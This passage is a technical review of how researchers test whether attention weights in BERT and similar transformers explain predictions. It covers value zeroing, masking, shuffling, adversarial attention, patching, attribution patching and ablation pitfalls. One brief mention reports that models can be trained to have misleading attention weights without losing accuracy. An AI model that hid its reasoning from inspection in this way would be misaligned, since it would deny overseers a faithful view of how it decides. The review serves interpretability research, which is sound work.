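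The researchers first measured what share of each method's total score for the masked position went to the cue word. Value zeroing gave the cue a larger share than the other methods did across BERT's layers. Raw attention did worse than random scores. Gradient-based scores, which here used the gradient for each token's vector instead of each attention weight, highlighted the cue only in early layers.

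Two further tests compared the scores with independent measurements. In the first, the researchers trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict from the masked token's vector at each layer whether the cue was singular or plural. They then checked whether the probe did well at the layers where a method gave the cue a high score. In the second, they blanked out one input word at a time and checked whether the model's confidence in the right answer fell most for the words with the highest scores. The table gives the rank correlations for BERT, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

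| Score | Probe, before fine-tuning | Probe, after | Blanking, before | Blanking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Attention with value-vector length | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| DeepLift (gradient-based) | −0.97 | −1.00 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value zeroing had the highest correlation in every column. Including the length of the value vector already improved the correlation substantially over raw attention, as expected if many large weights fall on small value vectors.

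The probe test is weaker evidence against gradients than its strongly negative correlations suggest. The probe improves with depth because the masked token's vector accumulates information about the cue. Once it holds that information, the cue's own vector may no longer affect the prediction much, and a low gradient would be correct. The gradient measures whether the final prediction still depends on the cue's vector at that layer, while value zeroing measures whether the layer's output depends on it.

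The blanking test is closer to a causal check on the prediction, but its best correlation was only 0.31. The test also required combining the value-zeroing scores of all layers, which the researchers did by multiplying the layers' maps. This is an approximation, so the modest correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the scores for single layers are inaccurate.

Value zeroing keeps all attention weights fixed, so it misses how the weight on a special token reduces the contribution of other words. It would therefore give the [SEP] in the worked example a low score. Its results are more sensible when the goal is to find which words supply information. In the test sentence "The pictures of some hat [MASK] scaring Marcus", value zeroing identified "pictures", whereas attention-based scores mainly highlighted [CLS], which had no role in the task.

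Setting a value vector to zero isn't quite neutral either. BERT computes each value vector as a matrix product plus a learned constant vector. Since the attention weights sum to one, the head output normally includes this constant in full, wherever the head attends. Zeroing a weight or a value vector removes part of the constant, while masking leaves it intact. Some of the effect of value zeroing can therefore come from losing part of this constant, which carries no information about the token.

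### Removing weights until the prediction changes

Value zeroing scores a token by its effect on one layer. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights predict the effect of removal on a model's final decision. They used pre-BERT text classifiers that predicted the topics of Yahoo questions or the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five or ten classes per dataset.

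Half of their models were hierarchical, attending first to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences. The other half were flat, with one attention layer over all the words. Each type came in three versions, with a recurrent encoder that reads the whole sequence in both directions, a convolutional encoder that combines each item only with its close neighbours, or no encoder. There were 24 models in all, 16 of them with encoders.

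Serrano and Smith intervened only on the final attention layer, which computes a single set of weights for the document and passes the weighted sum of the item vectors to a linear classifier. They set the chosen weights to zero and renormalised the others, which is masking as defined here. They renormalised because the document vector would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

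With a linear classifier, the masking formula also holds for the class scores. Masking item j changes the scores by a_j / (1 − a_j) times the difference between the document vector's scores and the scores item j would produce alone. If every sentence in a review points to the same rating, masking the one with the largest weight changes little.

The first experiment removed a single weight. Serrano and Smith compared removing the item with the highest weight with removing another item chosen at random. They measured each effect by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two output distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

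ΔJS = JS(p, q_top) − JS(p, q_random)

Here p is the original distribution over classes and each q is the distribution after one removal. ΔJS was positive in the vast majority of cases, so the highest weight usually had more effect than a random one. Nearly all the exceptions were close to zero, and they tended to occur when the two weights were almost equal. But a large weight often made little difference. Even when the highest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, many values of ΔJS were near zero.

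Changes in the predicted class show this more starkly. In the hierarchical recurrent models, neither removing the top weight nor removing the random one changed the class for 84.2% to 89.6% of documents, depending on the dataset. For only 7.6% to 12.2%, removing the top weight changed the class and removing the random one did not. These models typically attend to ten or fewer sentences, so Serrano and Smith found it surprising that removing the most attended one so rarely changed the class. They suggest that several sentences often each contain enough evidence for the right classification.

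A second experiment removed items one after another until the predicted class changed. The better a ranking identifies the items behind a decision, the fewer removals it should need. Serrano and Smith compared four orders of removal:

- a random order
- attention weight, from highest to lowest
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, from highest to lowest
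- the product of the attention weight and that gradient

Removing the highest attention weights first often changed the decision with fewer removals than a random order, but ranking the weights by gradient did clearly better. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order in over half of the documents. In all 16, the documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the product of attention and gradient often needed slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradient alone. For most models, the gradient and product orders also removed less total attention than the attention order before the decision changed, often by about 0.25 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

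The masking formula suggests why. If an item supports the predicted class less than the rest of the document does, removing it makes the model more confident, however large its weight. The gradient can separate such items from supporting ones, which an attention ranking cannot do. The weight still affects the size of a single removal's effect. In 14 of the 24 models, removing only the top item by gradient changed the decision less often than removing the top item by attention. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight, which combines direction and weight, changed the decision more often than ranking by attention in all 24. The gradient's advantage in longer sequences of removals must therefore come mostly from documents where removing one item was not enough to change the decision.

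None of the rankings generally gave short explanations. For some combinations of model and ranking, at least half of the documents kept their predicted class until almost every item was removed. This was especially clear in the flat recurrent models, which usually attend to hundreds of words. Decisions changed much sooner in the convolutional versions, and sooner still in the models without an encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention weights were generally at least as good a guide as gradients, although ranking by their product often changed the decision with fewer removals than either.

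Serrano and Smith attribute the difference to mixing before the attention layer. A recurrent encoder can spread information from a few informative words across the vectors of many others, so that removing any small set of attention weights does not cut off that information. Without an encoder, each vector represents only its own word, so removing its attention weight removes that word's information.

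These results don't transfer directly to BERT. Serrano and Smith tested a single final attention layer with one set of weights, and they say that multi-head attention, self-attention and lower layers might behave differently. The nearest equivalent in BERT is the attention of [CLS] in the last layer of a fine-tuned classifier, but 12 heads, the residual connection and a feed-forward network all shape that layer's output. The eleven earlier layers have also already mixed information across the whole sequence. In this respect, BERT is closer to the recurrent models, in which attention weights were a poor guide, than to the models without an encoder.

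## Replacing attention weights: permutation, constants and patching

A researcher can replace all of a head's attention weights instead of just removing attention from a token. The new weights can come from shuffling the old ones, making them all equal, searching for weights that leave the prediction unchanged, or copying weights from another input, and this choice affects what the result means. The new weights can still be positive and sum to one, so that a softmax could have produced them.

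### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested a simple model in which a recurrent network turned each word into a vector, a single attention layer averaged the vectors, and an output layer predicted the answer from that average. They trained it on seven binary classification tasks, such as classifying film reviews, news topics and hospital discharge summaries. They also trained it to answer questions about CNN articles and the short synthetic stories in bAbI, and to decide whether one sentence entails another, using SNLI.

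They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of each word's importance. One is the absolute gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other is the change in the prediction after deleting the word. The table gives average rank correlations (Kendall's τ), where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A range covers the different classes of a dataset. In the "separate words" version, no recurrent network mixes the words before the attention layer.

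| Dataset | Gradient, recurrent | Gradient, separate words | Deletion, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Diabetes records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

In the recurrent models, attention weights had low rank correlations with both gradients and the effects of deleting words. Irrelevant words add noise to these correlations, but noise alone doesn't explain the low values, because gradients and deletion generally agreed much better with each other than with attention. The correlations were higher in the simple model that processes words separately, partly because a word's gradient in that model contains its attention weight as a factor.

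In the second test, Jain and Wallace intervened directly. They shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times without changing the word vectors, and took the median change in the output. They measured the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. The output changed little for many texts that had one dominant weight. Positive diabetes cases were an exception, probably because a few words in those records are strong evidence and the prediction fails if the model doesn't attend to them.

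In the third test, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In many cases, the difference between the two sets of weights was close to its theoretical maximum. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was". The model scored the review 0.01 with either set, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

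Such alternatives are easy to find because of how these models compute predictions. In a binary classifier with a linear output layer, each word vector h_j contributes a number s_j = θ · h_j, where θ is the vector of output weights. The prediction depends only on the weighted average Σ_j a_j s_j, so any attention weights a_j that give the same average give the same prediction. For a text of T words, the attention weights can change in T − 2 independent directions without affecting the prediction, or 177 for an average IMDB review of 179 words. If the recurrent network has also spread the evidence across many words, the numbers s_j are similar, and even shuffling the attention weights at random barely changes the average.

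### Would a trained model produce these weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, summarise two of the reply's objections. The first is that more than one explanation can be valid, so the existence of alternative weights doesn't discredit the original ones. The second is that Jain and Wallace chose new weights freely for each example after training, whereas a real attention layer computes the weights for every example with the same parameters. Jain and Wallace had already noted that their attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

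Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests:

- Make all the weights equal, to see whether the task needs attention at all.
- Retrain the model with different random seeds, to see how much its attention varies anyway.
- Give the trained weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately, to see whether they help it.
- Train a complete second model to make the same predictions with different attention.

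The last test minimises the following loss for an adversary a and the original model b:

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ JSD(α_a, α_b)

TVD is the total variation distance between the two models' predictions, JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their attention weights, and λ sets the weight of the attention difference. Training rarely reached the extreme weights the free search had found, even though the loss rewarded them.

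Tutek and Šnajder repeated this test but drew few conclusions from it. The adversary has to match the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, which probably pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and therefore towards similar attention. A large divergence in attention is also hard to interpret without knowing which words are real evidence, since the adversary's attention might be a second good explanation. They also cite Pruthi and colleagues (2019), who added a training penalty that moved attention away from chosen words without reducing accuracy. A model can therefore be trained to have misleading attention weights.

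This reply matters less for the causal question than for the further claim that the original weights give no information about how the model reached its prediction. If a model gives the same prediction after its attention weights are shuffled, the shuffling had no effect on the prediction for that input, whether or not the model could have produced the shuffled weights itself.

### Why the task matters

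Serrano and Smith also worked mainly with text classification. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) suspected that the choice of task had shaped these results. They compared tasks with one text, tasks with two texts, and translation. They shuffled the weights at test time, or made them all equal, at test time only or during training as well. Some of their results for recurrent models with a standard attention layer follow, in percentage points of accuracy, or in BLEU points (a measure of overlap with reference translations) for Multi30k.

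| Dataset | Original score | Equal, training and test | Equal, test only | Shuffled, test only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN questions | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Multi30k translation | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

On IMDB, a model trained with equal attention weights scored less than one point below one with learned weights, so learning the weights added little. Imposing equal weights at test time on a model trained with learned weights lowered its score by six points. A drop at test time therefore shows that the model relied on its learned weights, but not that the task requires them.

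Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention over a single text works as a gate, because each word's weight depends only on its own vector, apart from the rescaling that makes the weights sum to one. With two texts, the weight of a word in one text also depends on the other text.

Their formulas suggest a more specific reason for the collapse on SNLI. The classifier receives only the weighted average of the first sentence's vectors, so the second sentence can influence the answer only through the attention weights. Fixing the weights removes that influence, and accuracy fell to about 34%, roughly chance for three classes. This large causal effect of attention comes from a design in which attention is the only connection between the two texts.

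Unlike the recurrent models, BERT lets every token attend to both sentences in all 12 layers. Vashishth and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on a single-text task and a two-text task, then shuffled the attention weights in a growing number of layers. Performance fell substantially on both tasks, so the single-text result for recurrent models did not hold for BERT.

They explain this by noting that a BERT weight depends on two tokens, the one that attends and the one it attends to. The amount of disruption probably matters too. In the recurrent models, shuffling affected one average, taken after the recurrent network had already combined the words. In BERT, tokens exchange information only through attention, so shuffling it in several layers disturbs every token's vector repeatedly. The experiment shows that BERT needs its attention patterns as a whole, but it can't show which weights matter. Experiments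 that replace the patterns with constant attention matrices, one layer or head at a time, come closer to showing that.

Shuffling can also greatly change the output of a head that attends mostly to [SEP]. In the earlier worked example, the head's weights on [SEP], word A and word B were 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Their values were 0.05, 2 and −1, so the output was 0.185. Swapping the weights of [SEP] and word A raises the output to 1.784, while equal weights raise it only to 0.35. Shuffling can therefore have a large effect because it moves a large weight onto a word with a large value vector, even if [SEP] contributed little to the original output.

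### Changes that leave the head output exactly the same

The recurrent classifiers could keep their predictions when their attention weights changed because they reduced the attention average to a few class scores. In BERT, different weights can even produce exactly the same head output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that for long inputs, a head's output doesn't uniquely determine its attention weights, which they call being not identifiable.

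The proof compares the number of weights with the number of entries in a value vector. Suppose the input has n tokens and each value vector has d entries. A change δ_j in the weights of one token leaves the head output the same if:

Σ_j δ_j v_j = 0

This is a system of d equations, one for each entry, in n unknowns, so at least n − d independent changes satisfy it. Keeping the sum of the weights at one adds the equation Σ_j δ_j = 0, which leaves at least n − d − 1. BERT-base has d = 64, so with 128 tokens, at least 63 of the 127 independent directions that keep the sum of a token's weights at one leave the head output exactly the same.

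The three-token example shows how large such a change can be. Its values are single numbers, so one direction remains, and the head can follow it until the weight of [SEP] reaches zero:

| Token | Value | Original weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Word A | 2 | 0.08 | 0.395 |
| Word B | −1 | 0.02 | 0.605 |
| Head output | | 0.185 | 0.185 |

Masking [SEP] raised the output of this head by 1.215, because the attention weights on the other two tokens kept their ratio of four to one. With a different ratio, the head can produce its original output without [SEP].

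Some of these changes would require negative weights, which a softmax can't produce. Brunner and colleagues point out that softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of the 63 directions keeps them all positive. But that step may have to be very small. In the example, the weight of [SEP] can fall to zero, but it can rise only to 0.93 before word B's weight reaches zero. If [SEP] receives 90% of the attention in a 128-token input, the other 127 tokens have an average weight of 0.0008, so any step that lowers one of them soon brings it to zero. The proof therefore shows that the weights are not unique, but not that very different weights are always available.

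The objection applies more strongly to effective attention, a corrected attention map that Brunner and colleagues derive from the proof. They subtract the whole part of the weights that doesn't affect the head output, without requiring the rest to be positive or sum to one. In the three-token example, the effective weights are 0.002 for [SEP], 0.074 for word A and −0.037 for word B. These weights reproduce the output of 0.185, but no softmax could generate them. Brunner and colleagues accept this and suggest that the signs may be informative.

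They computed effective attention for BERT-base on the Wikipedia segments that Clark and colleagues had used. The peak of attention to [SEP] in the middle layers and the sharp peak on punctuation in the last layers both disappeared. The example suggests that effective attention, like zeroing, gives [SEP] a low score because its value is small, and that it does not measure what would happen if the freed attention went to other tokens.

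The result also depends on input length. With fewer than 64 tokens, the only solution to the equations is generally to leave the weights unchanged, and effective attention equals ordinary attention. The correlation between the two falls as inputs get longer. Inputs in the development set of the paraphrase task MRPC average 58 tokens, so for many of them the head output determines the weights. Even in longer inputs, where the proof applies, moving attention from one token to another always changes the head output unless their value vectors are identical.

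### Patching the pattern, the values or both

Shuffled and equal weights have no connection to what the head would compute on real text. Patching instead takes the replacement weights or vectors from a second run of the same model. This second run uses the donor input, while the researcher measures the prediction on the source input. The two inputs usually differ in one respect, such as a single word, and their token positions must match so that each copied weight or vector goes to the right place.

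For one head, with donor quantities marked by a dash (′), there are three basic replacements:

- Pattern only: Σ_j a′_ij v_j
- Values only: Σ_j a_ij v′_j
- Both: Σ_j a′_ij v′_j

Patching a head's attention pattern isolates the effect of attending to different positions while their content stays the same. Vig and colleagues did this by inserting attention weights from a sentence with a different pronoun. Patching the values instead isolates the effect of different content at the same positions. Patching both replaces the head's entire output for a token.

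The separate effects don't necessarily add up to the joint effect. Suppose the example head is the source, and on the donor input its weights are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 and the value of word A is −2 instead of 2.

| Patched quantity | Head output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.185 | – |
| Pattern | 1.115 | +0.930 |
| Values | −0.135 | −0.320 |
| Both | −1.285 | −1.470 |

On the donor input, the head attends more to word A because of something about the donor's version of that word. Copying only the attention pattern applies that extra attention to the source's version, which pushes the output the other way. Copying the pattern alone can therefore produce an effect with the opposite sign to the whole head's effect.

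Patching also can't detect the effect of anything the two inputs share. If a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.9 on both inputs, and the value vector of [SEP] is the same in both, patching the weight or the value vector changes nothing. That result doesn't show whether attention to [SEP] has an effect, because masking [SEP] could still have a very large one.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, use a small decoder trained on arithmetic to show what patching can reveal beyond removal tests. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the model has to output the digit at that position when N is written in base B. A linear probe could recover N/B^D almost perfectly from the vector at the token for D, which suggested that the model computed this quotient there and passed it on to the answer.

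Blocking attention from the answer positions to that token in all ten layers cut accuracy from 99.8% to 32.1%. The model evidently needs this route, but the drop doesn't show what information the route carries. Darade and Thorat then replaced the keys and values that the answer positions took from the token, using donors that differed from the source in only one of the three numbers. The queries still came from the source, so the model recomputed its attention weights using source queries and donor keys for that token. The model always gave the source's answer when the donor differed in N or B, but gave the donor's answer in 99.8% of cases when it differed in D. The route therefore carried information about D, not the quotient, even though the token's vector contained the quotient.

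Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, compared attention with patching in a two-layer encoder that classifies from a [CLS] token, as BERT does. Its inputs were sequences of 128 numbers that describe elliptic curves. Konda ran the model on a curve from each of two classes and copied the residual vector at one position at a time from one run into the other. In one first-layer head, [CLS] gave position 11 about 10% of its attention, yet patching that position changed the output by less than 1% of the difference between the two runs. Position 31 received less than 1% of that head's attention and had the largest effect, 3.4%. A residual patch also affects the output through the other heads, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this head's weights. But it does show that the position with the most influence on the output may not be among those a head attends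 to most.

### Blocking, ablating and patching in the same encoder

Comparing several interventions directly requires testing them on the same behaviour in the same model. *Deneb-Vritra* does this with Laya, a classifier built on ModernBERT-large, a more recent BERT-style encoder with 28 layers of 16 heads each. Laya receives a text, a question and several answer options, each with a name and a description. A marker token precedes each option, and the model computes the option's score from that marker's final vector.

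The researchers wanted to know why the model follows an option's name when the name contradicts its description. They moved every name to another option's description and counted how often the model picked the option that now had the correct name. Their fine-tuned version picked that option for 66.9% of 320 synthetic questions. With the names in their original places, it was 90.3% accurate.

They first blocked attention between particular groups of tokens, in every head of the chosen layers. The study counts layers from 0.

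| Blocked attention | Layers | Followed the name | Accuracy, original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| Marker to its option's name | 14–17 | 16.2% | 90.0% |
| Marker to its option's name | All | 3.8% | 90.6% |
| Marker to its option's description | 14–17 | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| Marker to the text and closing separator | All | 64.1% | 90.3% |

Blocking attention to the name in four layers removed most of the behaviour, while blocking attention to the description strengthened it. The markers evidently combine both sources in these layers, and the name usually has more influence. The share of the markers' attention that fell on the text rose from 3% in the first layer to 33% in the last, yet removing all of it left accuracy unchanged (last row). This attention therefore had almost no direct importance, though the markers can still get information about the text from other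 tokens that have attended to it.

The researchers then ablated heads one at a time, replacing each one's output with its average over other inputs. Among the 448 heads, the largest effect was 8.8 percentage points. They ranked the heads on two sets of answer options and tested the ranking on two others. On those two, the model followed the name 75.0% of the time before ablation. Ablating the top ten heads lowered this only to 66.9%. Ablating the top 80 lowered it to 29.4%, but accuracy with the original names, measured on all the questions, fell to 41.9%. The behaviour was spread over many heads that also have other functions, so blocking one kind of attention in all of them was far more selective than disabling whole heads.

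Across 13 groups of four layers, the average attention from markers to names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking it, though this is less certain because the groups overlap. Across single heads, the correlation between attention to names and the effect of ablation was 0.01. Of the two heads with the largest effects, one gave the name 72% of the marker's attention and the other gave it almost none. Ablation removes everything a head does for all tokens, so ablating a head can change the result even if the head doesn't attend from marker to name.

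In the patching test, the researchers copied residual vectors, not attention weights, from a run of the same question with its original names. They copied the vectors of one group of tokens at a time and measured how much of the correct option's original lead this restored. Copying the markers' vectors restored at most 4% at layer 12, 70% to 90% at layer 16 and 96% or more at layer 20. Copying the names' vectors restored less at later layers, from about 90% at layer 12 to about 20% at layer 20. So information about the name moves into the markers' vectors mainly around layers 13 to 19, which matches the layers where blocking worked.

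Blocking and patching gave different results for the descriptions. Blocking the markers' attention to them raised the rate of following the name by 19 points, but patching the description tokens never restored more than a few per cent. The descriptions were the same in both runs, so the patch had little to change, even though the model was using them.

A weak effect can also make it look as if a model has stopped using information that it still receives. A version of the model trained with randomised names followed the name for only 11.2% of the questions, but the rate rose to 55.9% when the researchers blocked its attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17. The markers still received information from the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed it.

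These results come from synthetic questions and a single architecture. The researchers had also predicted that the first third of the model's layers would take in the names, but blocking there had almost no effect.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Patching millions of attention weights one at a time is expensive, so attribution patching estimates all the effects from one gradient computation. If z is the source's value of some internal quantity and z′ is the donor's, then:

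L(patched) − L(source) ≈ (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂z

For the attention weights of one token, the estimate is Σ_j (a′_ij − a_ij) g_i · v_j. The head output is linear in the weights, so errors can only come from later parts of the model. For a query, key or attention logit, the estimate also treats the softmax as linear, which can make it very inaccurate.

In the saturated two-token head from the discussion of gradients, one token has a weight of 0.999 and a logit lead of 6.9. If the donor input reverses that lead, the weight falls by 0.998, but attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.001 × 13.8, or about 0.014, which is about 70 times too small. Attribution patching can also overestimate the change. If the two tokens start with equal weights, the gradient is 0.25, so a drop of 6.9 in the logit difference gives a predicted fall of 1.7. That is impossible for a weight that starts at 0.5, and the actual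 fall is 0.499.

AtP*, the corrected method from Kramár and colleagues, avoids both errors by recomputing the softmax exactly, but it still treats everything after the attention weights as linear.

Those later parts can cause large errors too, according to McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. McCann replaced component outputs with their averages and compared the measured change in loss with the gradient estimate. In five small transformers trained on bracket sequences, the correlation ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 and was negative in three. In Pythia-70m, a decoder trained on ordinary text, the correlation was 0.05, and the estimates were 10 to 100 times smaller than the measured effects.

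McCann attributes this to training, which leaves the model near a minimum of the loss, where gradients are small. This can only be part of the explanation, since training pushes the gradients for the model's parameters towards zero, but not necessarily those for its internal vectors. The Pythia comparison covered six components, each an entire layer block, on eight short passages. Replacing a whole block's output is a much larger change than replacing an attention weight, so the factor of 10 to 100 doesn't apply to single weights in BERT.

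Integrated gradients with 32 points raised the correlation to 0.98 in Pythia and above 0.999 in the small models. As McCann points out, the definition of integrated gradients guarantees this agreement, apart from errors due to rounding and step size. Using them also removes the main advantage of attribution patching, because they need 32 gradients for each component, while measuring the effect directly takes one additional run.

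## What can make an intervention result misleading

Changing a weight or head and rerunning the model avoids the errors of a gradient estimate, but the result can still mislead. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from experiments that removed whole heads from decoders. BERT has the same output matrix, softmax and normalisation, so the same mistakes are possible in BERT, including in tests of single attention weights.

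### Removing the wrong thing

Each attention layer joins its heads' outputs into one vector, where every head has its own slice (64 numbers in BERT-base). The layer then multiplies this vector by the output matrix W^O, and each number in the result can contain contributions from all the heads. Setting a slice to zero therefore removes a head only if it is done before the multiplication.

In an invented layer with two heads, the heads output 3 and 1, and W^O turns these into their sum and difference, (4, 2). Removing the first head correctly, by zeroing its output before the multiplication by W^O, gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first number after the multiplication gives (0, 2), which removes only part of each head's contribution.

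Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code for GPT-2 small, a decoder with 144 heads. Huang used both the faulty method and the correct one to measure each head's effect on completing a repeated list of four words. The two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five again did not overlap.

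A faulty ablation still changes the output, so a plausible effect doesn't prove that the code is correct. Huang's code therefore checks that the ablation zeroes only the chosen head's slice of the input to W^O, and that the original output returns once the ablation is switched off. For an attention weight, the equivalent check is to print the edited row of weights.

### A measure that cannot register the effect

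GPT-2 small got none of Huang's 200 addition problems right. No ablation can lower an accuracy of 0.0%, so ablating any head would look harmless on this task. The model was 99.5% accurate on the copying task, so its accuracy could fall, but only if an ablation changed which word the model ranked first.

Huang instead measured the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer, in nats. This log-probability averaged −7.44 on addition and −0.83 on copying. The copying average corresponds to a probability of about 44%, which could still fall a lot even though nearly all the model's answers were right.

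Like the gradient of the loss, log-probability flattens out when a classifier is very confident, as fine-tuned BERT models often are. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 99.9%, which is a lead of 6.9 in the logits. An ablation that cuts this lead to 4.9 still leaves the probability at 99.3%, and the log-probability falls by less than 0.01 nats. The difference between the class logits shows the whole change of 2.

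Another solution is to choose harder inputs. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small decoders to sort or reverse lists of numbers and tested them on longer lists than those used in training. Ye aimed for a length at which accuracy was between 20% and 75%.

### Missing controls

A ranking of 144 heads always has a top five, even if the differences are noise. To rule this out, Huang split the copying examples in half, picked the five heads with the largest effects on one half and tested them on the other, where removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

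Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads. Their average effect was 0.029 nats, and none reached 0.412. Four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, where damage might affect everything downstream, so Huang drew another 1,000 sets using other heads from the same layers as the selected ones. Their average effect was 0.051 nats, and again none came close to 0.412.

These controls establish that the five heads matter more than most for copying, but not that they are specialised for it. Removing them also lowered the log-probability on addition by about 0.27 nats, only 0.139 less than on copying. Random sets of heads produced a difference at least that large often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. In a single rerun with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed in advance to reporting, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2,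 however, the selected heads affected copying much more than addition, with a p-value of 0.001.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used artificial strings of symbols to select eight heads in the decoder Pythia-410M. They then tested those heads on written reports, where the model had to judge which of two states more reports supported. Removing the heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random sets of eight heads from the same layers.

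### Zero, mean or another input

Removing a head means replacing its output with something else, and the measured effect is always relative to that replacement.

| Replacement | New head output | What the effect includes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Everything the head adds, including any constant part |
| Mean | The head's average over many inputs | Only what differs from that average |
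| Resampling | The head's output on another input | Losing this input's information and gaining the other's |

Zero is the most artificial of the three replacement values, since a trained head almost never outputs it. In BERT, replacing a head's output with zero also removes the constant part of that output, which mean replacement keeps. A resampled output is one the head does produce, but it may contradict the rest of the text.

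Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that zero isn't even a neutral value. They compare true and false versions of the same statement. If a neuron's activation is a on the original statement and a′ on its partner, they place any replacement value v on a scale they call the dose:

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′) / 2

A dose of 1 is the original activation, 0 is the midpoint between the paired statements' activations, and −1 is the partner's activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Setting it to 5 on both removes the difference. Setting the activation to 0 on the true statement gives a dose of −5, far beyond the false statement's value. On the false statement, it gives a dose of +5, which exaggerates the signal for "false" instead of removing it. Mean replacement lands near the midpoint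 on average, but its dose can still be far from 0 for pairs whose activations are close together.

The replacement also affects the normalisation. If removing a head makes the residual stream shorter, the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* gives the resulting change in the correct token's logit for a head with nothing but the final normalisation after it:

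Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if the logit were 15, S/S′ were 1.02 and ΔDE were −0.2, the first term would be +0.30 and the second about −0.20. Removing a head that supported the correct token would then raise that token's logit by about 0.1.

On the 2% of tokens where one head in the decoder Pythia-160M had the largest direct effect, S/S′ was above 1 for all tokens after zeroing the head, for 98.75% after mean replacement and for 90.66% after resampling. In BERT, such a change carries over to all later layers.

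The choice of replacement doesn't always change the conclusion. Ye compared gradient size with the effect of removal. On the sorting task, the rank correlation was 0.27 with mean replacement and 0.34 with zeroing. On reversal, it was 0.72 with mean replacement and 0.73 with zeroing. Repeating an experiment with a second replacement is an easy check, though Huang acknowledges not having done it.

Removing heads and restoring them can also show different heads to be important. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that predicts values in tables. On a simple multiplication task, ablating one head in layer 0 had by far the largest effect. When they instead copied head outputs from a clean run into a run on corrupted data, heads in layers 6 and 13 had the largest effects. Ablating another head in layer 0 had almost no effect, even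 though its attention was as concentrated as the first head's.

### Later layers that compensate

When a component is removed, later layers can compensate, so the total effect on the output can be small even if the component's direct effect is large. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this in GPT-2 small with prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads, known as name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. In the intact model, the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 2.57. Removing all three heads lowered this margin only to 2.29, which makes them look unimportant.

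When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise protected the answer, they removed the name movers again but fixed the backup heads' outputs at their values from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

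The mechanism works partly through attention weights. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the name movers cause backup heads to attend less to the name. Without the name movers, these heads copy the name more, and other heads that normally suppress it do so less. Removing attention in one layer can therefore change attention weights in the next.

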